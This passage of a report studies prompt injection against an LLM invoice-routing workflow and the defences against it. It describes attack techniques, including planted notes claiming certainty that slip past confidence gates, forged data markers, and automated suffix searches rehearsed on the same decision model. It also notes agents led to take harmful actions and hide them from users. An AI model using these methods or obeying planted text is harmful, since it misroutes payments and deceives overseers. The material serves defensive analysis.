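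Limits on individual values help in a similar way. The *Structured outputs* guide from the AI provider SubQ says that a required field still needs a value when the input has none, and suggests telling the model to use 0 in some cases. In the invoice workflow, a missing total would then be recorded as 0 and qualify for "pay" as a very small amount. Requiring an amount above zero prevents that, provided the schema still allows null for a missing total.

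But limits soon reject correct outputs. A maximum of 120 minutes would have caught the 180-minute meeting in Ray's test, but it would also have blocked every real three-hour meeting and still accepted 60 minutes for the 30-minute meeting. A rule that checks only the output can exclude values that are never or rarely right, but it can't distinguish a true value from a false one that would be normal on another invoice.

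An international bank account number (IBAN), for example, contains two check digits calculated from the rest of the number. If the invoice schema had a field for the account number, code could use these digits to catch almost any misread character. But an attacker's own account number would still pass, because its check digits are correct.

Some stricter rules can create errors. Suppose the schema allows only the company's known suppliers in the supplier field, and a bill arrives from an unknown firm called Noordveld Pompen. Without constrained decoding, the model would probably return that name, and the validator would reject it. With constrained decoding, the model has to pick a name from the list, and "Noordvliet Pumps BV" may well be the closest. If the model picks it, the output passes validation with the wrong supplier. Adding null or "unknown" to the list makes it much safer, although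 planted text could still lead the model to choose Noordvliet.

Shapiro and colleagues added business rules to one of their setups, in which every output already passed the schema. The average score rose from 0.920 to 0.933 for support requests and from 0.966 to 0.973 for questions about company policy, and did not change for database queries. With only 15 cases per task, this is weak evidence about business rules in general, but it gives no reason to expect large gains.

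Li's restaurant orders show more clearly which errors rules can catch. One customer asked for a burger with pineapple, which the restaurant doesn't offer, and a model added it to the order. Code could catch this by comparing the order with the menu. Another customer said "No dairy for me" and asked for fries with cheese sauce, which a model accepted. Code could catch this too, if the menu lists allergens and the model records the restriction in the object. If the model leaves the restriction out, the order passes the check.

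A third customer ordered two vegan bowls, "only one with avocado", and a model put avocado in both. No rule about the menu would catch the error, because two bowls with avocado is an ordinary order. Code or a person would have to compare the model's output with what the customer wrote.

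## Can the model or an input filter be made to ignore planted instructions?

Schema validation checks the model's answer after planted text has had its effect. Other defences act earlier. A builder can write rules into the prompt, choose a model that its developer has trained to resist injection, or screen documents before the model reads them. Each stops many attacks, but attackers who adapt to a defence often get past it.

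### Rules in the prompt

The simplest defence is to tell the model which text it should not obey. Yao and colleagues tried two versions on their news articles. For the first, they added a brief warning to the question, saying that the article was untrusted data and that the model must never follow instructions in it. For the second, they put markers before and after the article and gave the model fuller rules, which defined everything between the markers as data to classify and prohibited following any instruction found there.

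The table shows how often the strongest planted note, which claims that the attacker's label is certain, still hijacked the answer.

| System | No rules | Brief warning | Rules with markers | Position of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 100% | 100% | 2% | System message |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 100% | 99% | 2% | System message |
| gpt-6-luna | 100% | 99% | 33% | After the question |
| gpt-6-luna, same rules moved | Not tested | Not tested | 3% | System message |
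| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 76% | 0% | 0% | After the question |
| Jev 1.14 | 15% | 9% | 3% | After the question |

The brief warning barely helped the three LLMs, although it completely protected one of the two decision models. The fuller rules worked much better. On gpt-6-luna, the note hijacked 33% of articles when the rules followed the question, but only 3% when the same rules, word for word, were in the system message, and 1% when the system message also described the task. None of the rules changed accuracy on normal articles by more than one percentage point.

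An attacker who knows the markers can imitate them to make planted text appear to be outside the article. On gpt-6-luna, this forgery hijacked 89% of articles when the rules followed the question, but 4% when the same rules were in the system message. Builders can make forgery harder by having code remove the markers from incoming text or by generating a new random marker for each document.

The evidence is limited because Yao and colleagues tested the rules only on news, compared positions on only one model, and did not test the markers without the rules. But the system message in the invoice example has no such rules, and adding them would take almost no effort.

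### Training models to rank their sources

A system message probably carries more weight because developers train models to give it priority. Damianakis and Psounis trace these defences from OpenAI's Instruction Hierarchy through two academic methods, StruQ and SecAlign, to Meta SecAlign, an open-weight version.

The hierarchy approach trains a model on conflicts between sources and rewards it for following the one with more authority. StruQ adds a fixed format. *Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) describes it as combining structured inputs with training that separates instructions from data. SecAlign uses preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. For Noordvliet's invoice with a planted instruction to pay, the preferred answer would have the route "manager" and the other would have "pay". Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative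 to the other. Training on many such pairs should make the model less likely to obey instructions in documents, including ones it has never seen, but nothing guarantees this.

The large vendors now generate attacks automatically and train their models against them. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) describes training Gemini 2.5 on generated injections so that it keeps to the user's request. The training helped, but according to SecurityWeek, an attack that revises its text after each failure still succeeded 53.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5 in an email scenario, down from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0. OpenAI has used self-play to train an automated attacker called GPT-Red.

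Few companies that process invoices will train a model themselves, and those that use a hosted one usually can't change its weights. For them, this defence means choosing a model that resists injection well.

### Screening incoming documents

An input filter is a separate classifier that reads a document before the main model does and estimates whether it contains an injection. Some filters use only the text. Others, such as TaskTracker and Attention Tracker, check the main model's internal activity for signs of an attack, which requires access that providers of hosted models seldom give. A third type tries to locate the exact planted passage.

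The program then has to decide what to do with a flagged document. Google combines content classifiers with extra security instructions to the model. According to Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*, Gemini may warn the user, block the content or leave out the suspicious part. An unattended workflow has no user to warn, and leaving out part of an invoice might remove the total, so it is safer to send the whole document to a clerk.

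How much work this gives the clerk depends mostly on false alarms. In the résumé study, about one résumé in 1,400 contained a hidden instruction. Suppose that injections are equally common among 140,000 incoming documents, and that a filter catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of harmless documents:

```
documents with an injection:   100       flagged:     90
harmless documents:            139,900   flagged:  1,399
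share of flags that are real:  90 / 1,489 ≈ 6%
```

The clerk would find about 15 harmless documents for every real attack and might soon stop looking carefully. A company could make the filter less sensitive, but then it would miss more attacks. Yao and colleagues cite a study of input detectors that had this problem. The detectors separated attacks from normal text well overall, but they had no practical sensitivity setting.

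A filter is also a model that reads the attacker's words, so an attacker can write text to fool it too. Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026), in *FlipJev*, mention earlier work that evaded injection detectors with ordinary techniques for fooling text classifiers. In their own tests, a decision model judged whether records of an agent's actions were safe. A single note planted in the output of one of the agent's tools made the model approve up to 30% of the unsafe records it had previously judged correctly.

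### Text that people cannot see

False alarms become much rarer if a filter looks only for suspicious text that is also hidden, because an honest document rarely has both properties. PhantomLint, the tool that Murray built for PDFs and web pages, works in three steps:

1. It splits the document into blocks of text and compares each block with a short list of typical phrases, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions or claims that a candidate is well qualified. It looks for similar meaning as well as identical wording.
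2. If part of a block matches, the tool makes an image of the area of the page where the block should appear. It then reads the image with optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of text into text.
3. It compares the two versions. Suspicious words that are in the file but missing from the image are probably hidden.

The comparison does not depend on how someone hid the words. Murray tested the tool on 26 invented documents that covered every hiding method in the study, and it detected the hidden text in all of them. It also found the hidden instructions in all 113 real documents that contained them, and raised three false alarms on 3,257 papers accepted at ICML, a machine learning conference. At that rate, the clerk in the previous example would get about 130 false alarms instead of 1,399.

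The perfect score on real documents is weak evidence that the tool can catch unusual wordings. Murray found most of these documents by searching Google for common injection phrases, several of which are nearly the same as phrases on the tool's list. The conference papers are also inconclusive. Murray chose them because the organisers had reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, but the tool found none. Either the authors had removed the prompts by then or the tool missed them.

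PhantomLint took an average of 68 seconds per conference paper on a 2021 laptop, and 44 seconds per document on a set that included many short CVs. That is acceptable for invoices the company pays within 30 days, but perhaps too slow for messages from customers who expect an immediate reply.

A simpler option is to give the model only the text that OCR recovers from the page. This keeps hidden words from reaching the model, but visible instructions still get through. OCR also makes mistakes, and an error in the amount could cause the kind of misrouting that the company wants to prevent.

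### Models that can only choose

The company TypeSafe makes Jev, one of the two decision models that Yao and colleagues tested. Jev takes the developer's question and the untrusted content in separate fields, much like the parameterised prompt that Willison hoped for in 2022.

Two other studies found that Jev resists ordinary injections very well. Wu and Lim adapted 510 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents. In each case, Jev read a tool's output containing an attacker's request and then chose the next action. It chose the attacker's action in 9 cases (1.8%). When the request began with an order to ignore all previous instructions, the number fell to zero. Liu and colleagues tried a range of standard injections on Jev in 10,240 paired tests, and none changed a correct answer.

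Liu and colleagues then ran an automated search that used Jev's probabilities to gradually improve a suffix, a short piece of text added at the end. The search succeeded on 58 of 180 documents, and 2,000 queries took about two minutes. The suffixes never mentioned the subject of the question, so the correct answer stayed the same.

Some suffixes also worked on documents that were not used in the search. Across nine public datasets, one suffix per dataset flipped the model's decision on an average of 43% of these documents (range 10–67%). A suffix found using scientific papers flipped the decision on 90–100% of documents in five other tasks, such as deciding whether a news item was about sport. An attacker could therefore buy access to the same decision model that a company uses, run the search there, and send the company only the result, so the company could not notice the search. Yao and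 colleagues ran their own search, which produced text that hijacked 78% of articles on Jev and 95% on Microsoft's decision model.

Wu and Lim also ran an adaptive attack, but it was limited to 72 combinations of fixed parts and 24 extra queries per case. The success rate rose from 1.8% to 3.5% (18 cases). In their exploratory analysis, only one of these successes came from the 468 cases where Jev strongly preferred a safe action and the planted text was just part of a longer tool output. The other 17 came from the remaining 42 cases, where the decision was closer or the attacker had written most of what Jev read. Invoices meet the second condition because the supplier writes all of the text.

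The separate fields help against crude attacks, but they don't protect a model the way a parameterised query protects a database, because the model still has to combine the question with the content to reach an answer.

### Attackers who adapt

The results for Jev range from no attacks succeeding to nearly all of them succeeding, depending on whether the attacker could learn from failed attempts. Published defences in general have the same problem, because researchers often test a new defence on a fixed set of known attacks, while a real attacker can study the defence and write new ones.

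According to Liu and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, October 2025) describes attacks that bypassed 12 recent defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its own safety rules). The original reports for most of the 12 defences gave attack success rates near zero.

Later work supports this result. Damianakis and Psounis mention attack programs trained by reinforcement learning that defeat defences built into a model's training. They also compare common benchmarks with LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which people attacked an email assistant and could adjust to its defences. The contestants favoured techniques the benchmarks rarely include. A filter can therefore score well on a benchmark and still be weak against the attacks people would write against it.

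Adaptive tests can make a workflow look more vulnerable than it is. Liu and colleagues' search needed thousands of answers with exact probabilities, whereas a supplier who sends an invoice learns at most whether and when the company paid. Human attackers also usually fail. Only about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and one other contest achieved their goal. But an attacker who can rehearse on the same model elsewhere doesn't need feedback from the company, and the potential gain may justify a lot of rehearsal.

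### One attempt or two hundred

Vendors now publish the results of prompt injection tests on their models, but the results are hard to compare because the tests allow different numbers of attempts. The table gives recent results for Anthropic and OpenAI and an older one for Google.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | General injection test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |
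| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | Not specified | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Injections in content that agents process | Share of all attempts | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks by GPT-Red | Share of all attempts | 0.05% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Email scenario, adaptive attack | Repeated revisions | 53.6% |

The Opus 5 figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which draws on the model's July 2026 system card. The card is the vendor's report on its own tests. The earlier Opus 4.8 scored 5.5% on the same general test. Digital Applied (2026) took the Fable 5 result from Anthropic's system card for that model, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports the OpenAI figures. OpenAI describes the newer GPT-6 Astra as significantly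 more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, which agrees with PromptArmor's benchmark. That benchmark's 2.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is more current than the Google figure in the table.

The number of attempts matters because a many-attempt test usually counts a scenario as broken if any attempt succeeds. If p is the chance that one attempt works in a particular scenario, then:

```
success within k attempts = average over all scenarios of 1 − (1 − p)^k
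```

VentureBeat gives both kinds of rate for Claude Opus 4.6 on a system with a graphical interface, in figures from February 2026. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the success rate would have reached 79% after eight attempts and nearly 100% after 200.

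The likely explanation is that attacks work more easily in some scenarios than in others. Suppose they never work in 21.4% of scenarios and work 22.6% of the time in the rest. The formula then gives the real figures, 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% for 200. Other mixtures would fit too, but any of them would include some scenarios that resist repeated attacks and others where an attack soon succeeds. A company needs to know which group its workflow belongs to, and it can't learn that from the vendor's average.

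With Anthropic's safeguards, the 200-attempt attack success rate was still 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts against the same model succeeded, even without the safeguards. The setting can therefore matter more than the model, which is a good reason to test the actual workflow.

Persistent attackers succeeded against all 13 models in a public contest run by Gray Swan. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts, almost 600 per person, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper on the contest (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the American and British government institutes for AI security, so the vendors evidently take such tests seriously.

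A dishonest supplier would get far fewer attempts than these contestants, perhaps one per invoice. But the contest's goal was harder than misrouting an invoice, because an attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and hid it from the user. An unattended workflow has no user to hide the action from, and a single wrong word in the route field may be enough to misroute the invoice.

### Why false facts get through

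Suppose Noordvliet's invoice for 18,400 euros includes a false statement that the customer has cancelled part of the order and that the correct total is 4,840 euros. The statement contains no instruction.

A prompt rule against following instructions in the invoice doesn't cover a false total presented as a correction. Training a model to rank its sources doesn't help much either, because the false total doesn't conflict with anything the operator asked for. An input filter that flagged every correction would mostly flag those from honest suppliers, who send many more of them.

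Prompt rules did stop some false claims in the news test. The plain note, which falsely stated that editors had verified the attacker's label, hijacked 28–63% of articles on the three LLMs without rules and 1–10% with them. But the model could judge the topic from the article itself. It has less protection with an invoice, because it has no other source for what the customer cancelled. The rules may also work less well for extraction in general, because a model can follow "Treat this text as data" and still extract a false total.

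Hidden-text detection is the most promising of these defences against falsification, if it checks all the text. PhantomLint would probably miss a false total in white letters, because it runs OCR only on passages that resemble known injection phrases. A tool that compared every block of text with its image would find the mismatch, but it would take longer and raise more false alarms when OCR misread a legitimate invoice. The comparison would not catch a false total that Noordvliet printed in ordinary black type, because the text in the file would match the image.

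## Can a confidence score, a second model or a human reviewer catch the wrong decision?

A false total in ordinary black type gets past every defence that acts before the model answers. A company can also check the answer before the workflow acts on it, by looking at the model's confidence score, asking a second model, or sending the item to a person.

### The confidence gate

When a model picks a label from a list, some interfaces also return a probability for each option. A confidence gate sends an item to human review when the highest of these probabilities falls below a threshold. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Microsoft Agent Framework can escalate to a person when an agent's confidence is too low.

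The builder sets the threshold on clean items, meaning ones without planted text, because a company rarely has a collection of known hijacks. This step is called calibration. The builder first decides what share of clean items the reviewers can afford to see, such as 5%, which is the false alarm target. The model then labels a set of clean items, and the program gives each a score of 1 minus its top probability. With 100 clean items, the rule that Yao and colleagues used works out as follows:

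```
rank = (100 + 1) × (1 − 0.05) = 95.95, rounded up to 96
threshold = the 96th smallest score
```

At most four of the 100 items score above the threshold. If later clean items resemble these, each has on average no more than a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. For gpt-6-luna on news articles, this rule sent an answer to review when its top probability was below 0.62. An invoice workflow with the same cutoff would send a hijacked "pay" answer to a clerk if its probability were 0.61, but would release the money if it were 0.73.

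### Good ranking, poor detection

Hijacked answers tend to be less confident than clean ones. Yao and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hijacked answer is less confident than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On news, the AUROC was 0.92–0.93 for all five systems.

A confidence gate can have an AUROC of 0.95 and still catch no hijacks. Suppose every hijack has a top probability of 0.73 and the gate flags answers below 0.70. If 5% of clean answers are below 0.70 and the other 95% are above 0.73, each hijack is less confident than 95% of clean answers. The AUROC is therefore 0.95, but the gate flags no hijacks. This can happen because the AUROC compares hijacks with all clean answers, while the gate flags only answers below the cutoff.

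The table shows the share of successful hijacks that passed the gate at a 5% false alarm target, for the plain note about the editors' approval and for the stronger version that also claims certainty.

| LLM | Plain note, 100 calibration articles | Plain note, 500 calibration articles | Note claiming certainty, 100 | Note claiming certainty, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 67% | 36% | 99% | 95% |
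| Kimi-K3 | 54% | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 73% | 53% | 99% | 99% |

The top left figure comes from 189 eligible articles, of which the plain note hijacked 114. The gate flagged 38 of these hijacks and let the other 76 through, so the attack succeeded unnoticed on 40% of the eligible articles.

The claim of certainty works because it raises the top probability, which the gate compares with its threshold. In the tests with 100 calibration articles, the median top probability of a hijacked answer was 0.68–0.79 with the plain note and 0.96–0.99 with the stronger one. The attacker doesn't need to know the threshold or test the text on the model first.

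Calibrating on 100 items also makes the gate's miss rate unpredictable. When Yao and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 of their 500 calibration articles at random, gpt-6-luna's gate usually missed between 24% and 64% of plain-note hijacks. A company that wants to know how well its gate works probably needs several hundred clean items and some test attacks.

Two other studies they cite also found such checks to be weak. Hu and colleagues let a program act only on answers with a confidence score of at least 0.8, and 13.8% of attacked requests still ended in a wrong automatic action. Azizi and colleagues sent the least certain 10% of a safety model's decisions to review. Under attack, this lowered the rate of wrongly approved items only from 60% to 54%.

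### Five hundred reviews for eight hijacks

Attacks are rare, so most alarms are false. Suppose a company processes 10,000 items, of which 20 contain the plain note, and the gate performs as it did for gpt-6-luna with 500 calibration articles:

```
attacked items hijacked:       20 × 0.65    = 13
hijacks that pass the gate:    13 × 0.36    ≈ 5
hijacks sent to review:        13 − 5       = 8
clean items sent to review:    9,980 × 0.05 = 499
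```

Reviewers see about 500 clean items for 8 hijacks, and 5 hijacks go through. At three minutes per item, that is 25 hours of work, or about three hours for each hijack in the queue. Changing the false alarm target gives the following results:

| False alarm target | Clean items reviewed | Plain note: sent to review / passed | Note claiming certainty: sent to review / passed |
|---|---|---|---|
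| 1% | 100 | 2 / 11 | 0 / 20 |
| 5% | 499 | 8 / 5 | 1 / 19 |
| 10% | 998 | 10 / 3 | 3 / 17 |

Doubling the target from 5% to 10% adds 499 reviews and finds two more hijacks of either kind. The real yield could be lower, because the rates come from news articles and 20 attacks in 10,000 is more than the résumé study found.

Reviewing the clean items that a confidence gate flags can still catch ordinary errors. These items have the model's lowest confidence scores, so they should contain more than their share of such errors. Catching them was the original purpose of these gates, and it may justify using one even if it stops few attacks.

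### Asking a second model

Another common check is to ask twice and raise an alarm if the answers differ. Yao and colleagues gave a second LLM articles containing the note that claimed certainty. In every pairing of their three LLMs, when the note had hijacked the first model, the second chose the same wrong label 99–100% of the time. When they asked the same model again, with the question reworded and the options shuffled, it chose the attacker's label every time.

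The decision model Jev 1.14 was a much better second opinion. It chose the attacker's label in only 10–12% of the LLMs' hijacks. A gate that raised an alarm if Jev disagreed or the LLM's confidence was low missed only 22 of Kimi-K3's 192 hijacks and 23 of Qwen3.8-Flash's 193. Jev disagreed with gpt-6-luna on 6% of the clean calibration articles, so no confidence threshold could keep false alarms within the 5% target. A company that could tolerate a few more false alarms might still use the pair, since Jev repeated only 19 of gpt-6-luna's 187 hijacks.

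Not every decision model is a good check on an LLM. Microsoft-Decision-1, which was built from an open LLM, repeated 74–75% of the hijacks. Automated searches against Jev also showed that an attacker who knows the company uses it can write injections that target it too.

### Shared errors without an attacker

Agreement can also hide ordinary extraction errors. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, explains why with simple arithmetic. For an extracted amount:

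```
answer of model A = true value + shared error + A's own error
answer of model B = true value + shared error + B's own error
A − B             = A's own error − B's own error
```

Comparing two models' answers does not reveal an error they share. Suppose the software that converts Noordvliet's PDF to text drops the line with the total. Two models that read the converted text may both return the deposit of 4,840 euros instead. The comparison would then show a difference of zero, even though both answers are wrong by 13,560 euros.

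Gun tested this on 15,600 annual reports of American companies. Four open models read the same selected passages and recorded whether each report stated a numerical limit from a loan agreement, such as a maximum debt ratio. All four agreed on about 89% of the reports. Two newer models then read a sample of the reports in full, and Gun settled the disputed cases.

Of 140 sampled reports in which all four models found a limit, 138 contained one. When all four found none, an estimated 5% of the reports contained one, or about 1% under a narrower definition. All 16 sampled misses came from rules that the four models shared. In five, the program had not selected the relevant passage. In ten, the prompt or the code excluded that kind of limit. In the last, every model extracted the limit correctly, but a page break interrupted the sentence, so the validation code could not find the quotation and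 discarded all four records.

The readers were themselves LLMs and could share blind spots, so the 5% is approximate. The pattern still suggests that a company should be more suspicious when models agree that a field is missing than when they agree on a value.

Agreement is still useful for deciding what to review first. *OCR-Based Field Extraction for Archaeological Pottery Metadata* (2026) paired each of two text-recognition models with each of two extraction methods. Fields on which all four combinations agreed were correct 98.7% of the time, compared with a little over 87% overall. But 60% of one extraction method's errors and 71% of the other's occurred with both recognition models.

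Models can share errors even when they don't share a pipeline. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer, so two leading models may make a worse pair than their accuracy suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates what this does to a panel of nine LLM judges. If k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would be worth as much:

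```
effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2
```

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. With independent errors, that would have happened on fewer than one.

A model's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence that its answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 answers per question on hard science and mathematics problems. In one part of the science test, models were at least 80% consistent on 77% of the entries, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Reading an invoice is much easier, so the error rate should be far lower, but a model that repeatedly misreads a particular layout would also look consistent.

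### Models as checkers

A second model can check the first model's answer for mistakes instead of answering the question again. This can help with extraction. In *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025), 73.3% of the first model's values matched the reference answers, and 80.5% matched after a model graded and corrected them.

*Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025) describes another checker that did badly, a language model given a table of data from published sources in which researchers had put deliberate errors. The model approved nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also failed to detect two swapped columns and cited page numbers in support of the misplaced entries.

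In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of Claude's work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors. A mixed pair, with one review by Claude and one by another developer's model, found 56.7%. The second model may have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it was different, since two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair.

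A checker may miss errors partly because it doesn't look at the source. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed figures that another model had drafted from company accounts, and it could look up each line in the original. Almost every review checked either no figures or all of them, depending on the error rate and costs stated in the prompt. In all 20 reviews where the model looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. A builder who wants every amount checked should therefore use code to require a lookup for each one.

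These tests involved accidental errors. When someone has planted text in the invoice, a checker has the same weakness as a second opinion, because it has to read the invoice to judge the answer.

### What the reviewer sees

A human reviewer will not follow a planted instruction the way a model does, but may well approve the result. How often this happens depends partly on the approval screen. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers approved or denied requests from an AI agent. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals of supplier invoices, but planted text makes the agent put the raw invoice rows into the file. The request to send the file looks harmless because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary.

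| What the volunteers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped, but the further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance. Half of the requests were unsafe, which gave these volunteers more reason to be alert than a clerk who sees one attack a month. Even with the best screen, they approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who had to approve an agent's actions one by one allowed 40.3% of the actions that went beyond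 their request.

A clerk who sees only "Noordvliet Pumps BV, 4,840 euros, pay" can't tell that the invoice is for 18,400. The screen has to show the original invoice next to the extracted values, preferably with the source of each value marked. A summary by the same model would be a poor substitute because it could repeat the error.

### Automation bias

People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when they can see the evidence themselves, a tendency called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3%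 to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

The effect varies between groups and tasks. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports that a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, despite rating them as less trustworthy. It contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice. Reading a total off an invoice is easier than reading a mammogram, so clerks may do better if they look at the page.

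One way to make reviewers look is to ask for their own answer first. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that people are less likely to rely on AI uncritically when they decide before seeing its recommendation. A clerk could type in the total before the screen shows the model's value. This loses some of the time the model saves, so a company might do it only for items in the review queue.

### Habit and volume

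Reviewers may also become less careful with practice. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code by 400 people, each of whom had done at least ten. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last, and comments per review fell by 22%. The median time before a review arrived rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which probably reflects longer queues more than closer reading.

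The agents' code may have improved over the seven months, which would justify some of the extra approvals. Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly. But reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less, and approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise. At least part of the change is therefore plausibly due to reviewers increasingly approving out of habit.

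Some people stop reviewing an agent's actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those, the action was approved automatically. Approving each action manually could mean answering hundreds of prompts per session.

Two systems with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 29.6% of one system's work and 39.2% of the other's.

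A company can measure whether its reviewers are paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends tracking how quickly they approve items and how often they edit or reject them. It also recommends testing them with wrong proposals, while the program blocks any action that an approval would trigger. For example, a company could add a few invoices with altered totals to the queue each month. The share that clerks catch is better evidence of attention than an approval log, where careful and careless approvals look the same.

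### Timeouts and items that never reach the queue

A review step also needs a rule for when nobody answers. Tang and colleagues describe a public n8n template with separate branches for approved, rejected and timed-out requests. Timed-out requests go to a manager. If they were paid instead, an attacker could wait for a busy week or submit enough odd invoices to keep the reviewers busy. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a workflow can include a person who arrives too late or has no authority to stop the work.

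A human reviewer can catch errors only in the items they receive. Another n8n template that Tang and colleagues examined sends ambiguous invoices to a person on Slack, who records them as paid or unpaid or archives them. This design saves a lot of work, but the reviewer doesn't see wrong answers that look unambiguous.

A hijack gets through if the gate doesn't send it to review or if a reviewer approves it. In the example with 10,000 items, the gate sends 8 of the 13 hijacks to review. If reviewers approve a quarter of those, as the volunteers did on the best screen, they stop 6 and approve 2. Together with the 5 that were never reviewed, 7 get through. With the note claiming certainty, the gate sends only 1 of 20 hijacks to review, so better reviewers would make almost no difference.

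Gun also recommends reading a random sample of the items on which all the models agree. A company could do the same with items that pass its gate. This works well for estimating how often common errors occur, but it rarely finds an attack. If 5 hijacks are among the roughly 9,500 items that passed, a 1% sample has about a 5% chance of including any of them.

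## Which checks can tell a false value from a true one?

A clerk can notice that 4,840 euros is the wrong amount by comparing it with the total on the invoice, the price on the purchase order, or some other reference. Code can make many of the same comparisons for every item, including those that no clerk sees. The errors a check can catch depend on what it compares the value with.

In the table, an injected value is one that the model returned because of planted text. A false document is one whose visible text misstates the facts. A trusted record is data that the document's sender cannot alter.

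| The check compares the value with | Honest extraction error | Injected value | False document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself (check digits, ranges) | Catches some misread characters and extreme values | Rarely catches it | Rarely catches it |
| Other fields (line items and total) | Catches most errors in a single number | Catches it if the other fields still hold the true values | Catches it only if the sender's figures don't add up |
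| The source document (a quote or a position on the page) | Catches invented values | Seldom catches it, because the planted text usually contains the value | Does not catch it |
| Trusted records (order, goods receipt, supplier file) | Catches it if a record holds the same fact | Catches it if a record holds the same fact | Catches it if a record holds the same fact |

### Ranges and sums

Wu, Li and colleagues tested several of these checks together in *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026). Two language models read Chinese records of vibration tests on a satellite's solar array and filled in 76 fields. A program used some of the fields to decide where to reduce the shaking so that the array would stay within its limit of 65 g (65 times the acceleration of gravity).

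One range rule required this limit to be 1 to 20 times the strongest test level of 8 g, so it allowed any value from 8 to 160 g. If the correct limit is 65 g, the rule rejects 650 g, a decimal error, but accepts 56 g, which has two digits swapped. A range for invoice amounts has the same weakness, since any range wide enough for 18,400 euros will normally include 4,840.

Comparing fields is a stricter check. Suppose Noordvliet's invoice lists four pumps at 4,600 euros each, including tax. If the model misreads the total of 18,400 as 18,600, code can multiply the quantity by the price and find the mismatch. The same check would catch planted text that changes only the total. But an attacker can also plant a matching price, and a supplier who bills for pumps it never delivered will presumably submit an invoice that adds up.

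### Finding the value in the document

For a source check, the model returns evidence with each value, usually a quote. Code then looks for the quote in the document and checks that it contains the value:

```json
"amount": { "value": 18400, "quote": "Total due: EUR 18.400,00" }
```

Code that searches a document for an extracted amount has to account for number formats. A plain text search for "18400" finds nothing in "18.400,00", so the code rejects the right amount. A search for "18.4" finds a match in the first characters of the same number, so the code accepts an amount that is a thousand times too small. *VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one currency column, searching for the extracted value found no match for 688 of 1,263 fields because the extraction system had changed the format of the numbers.

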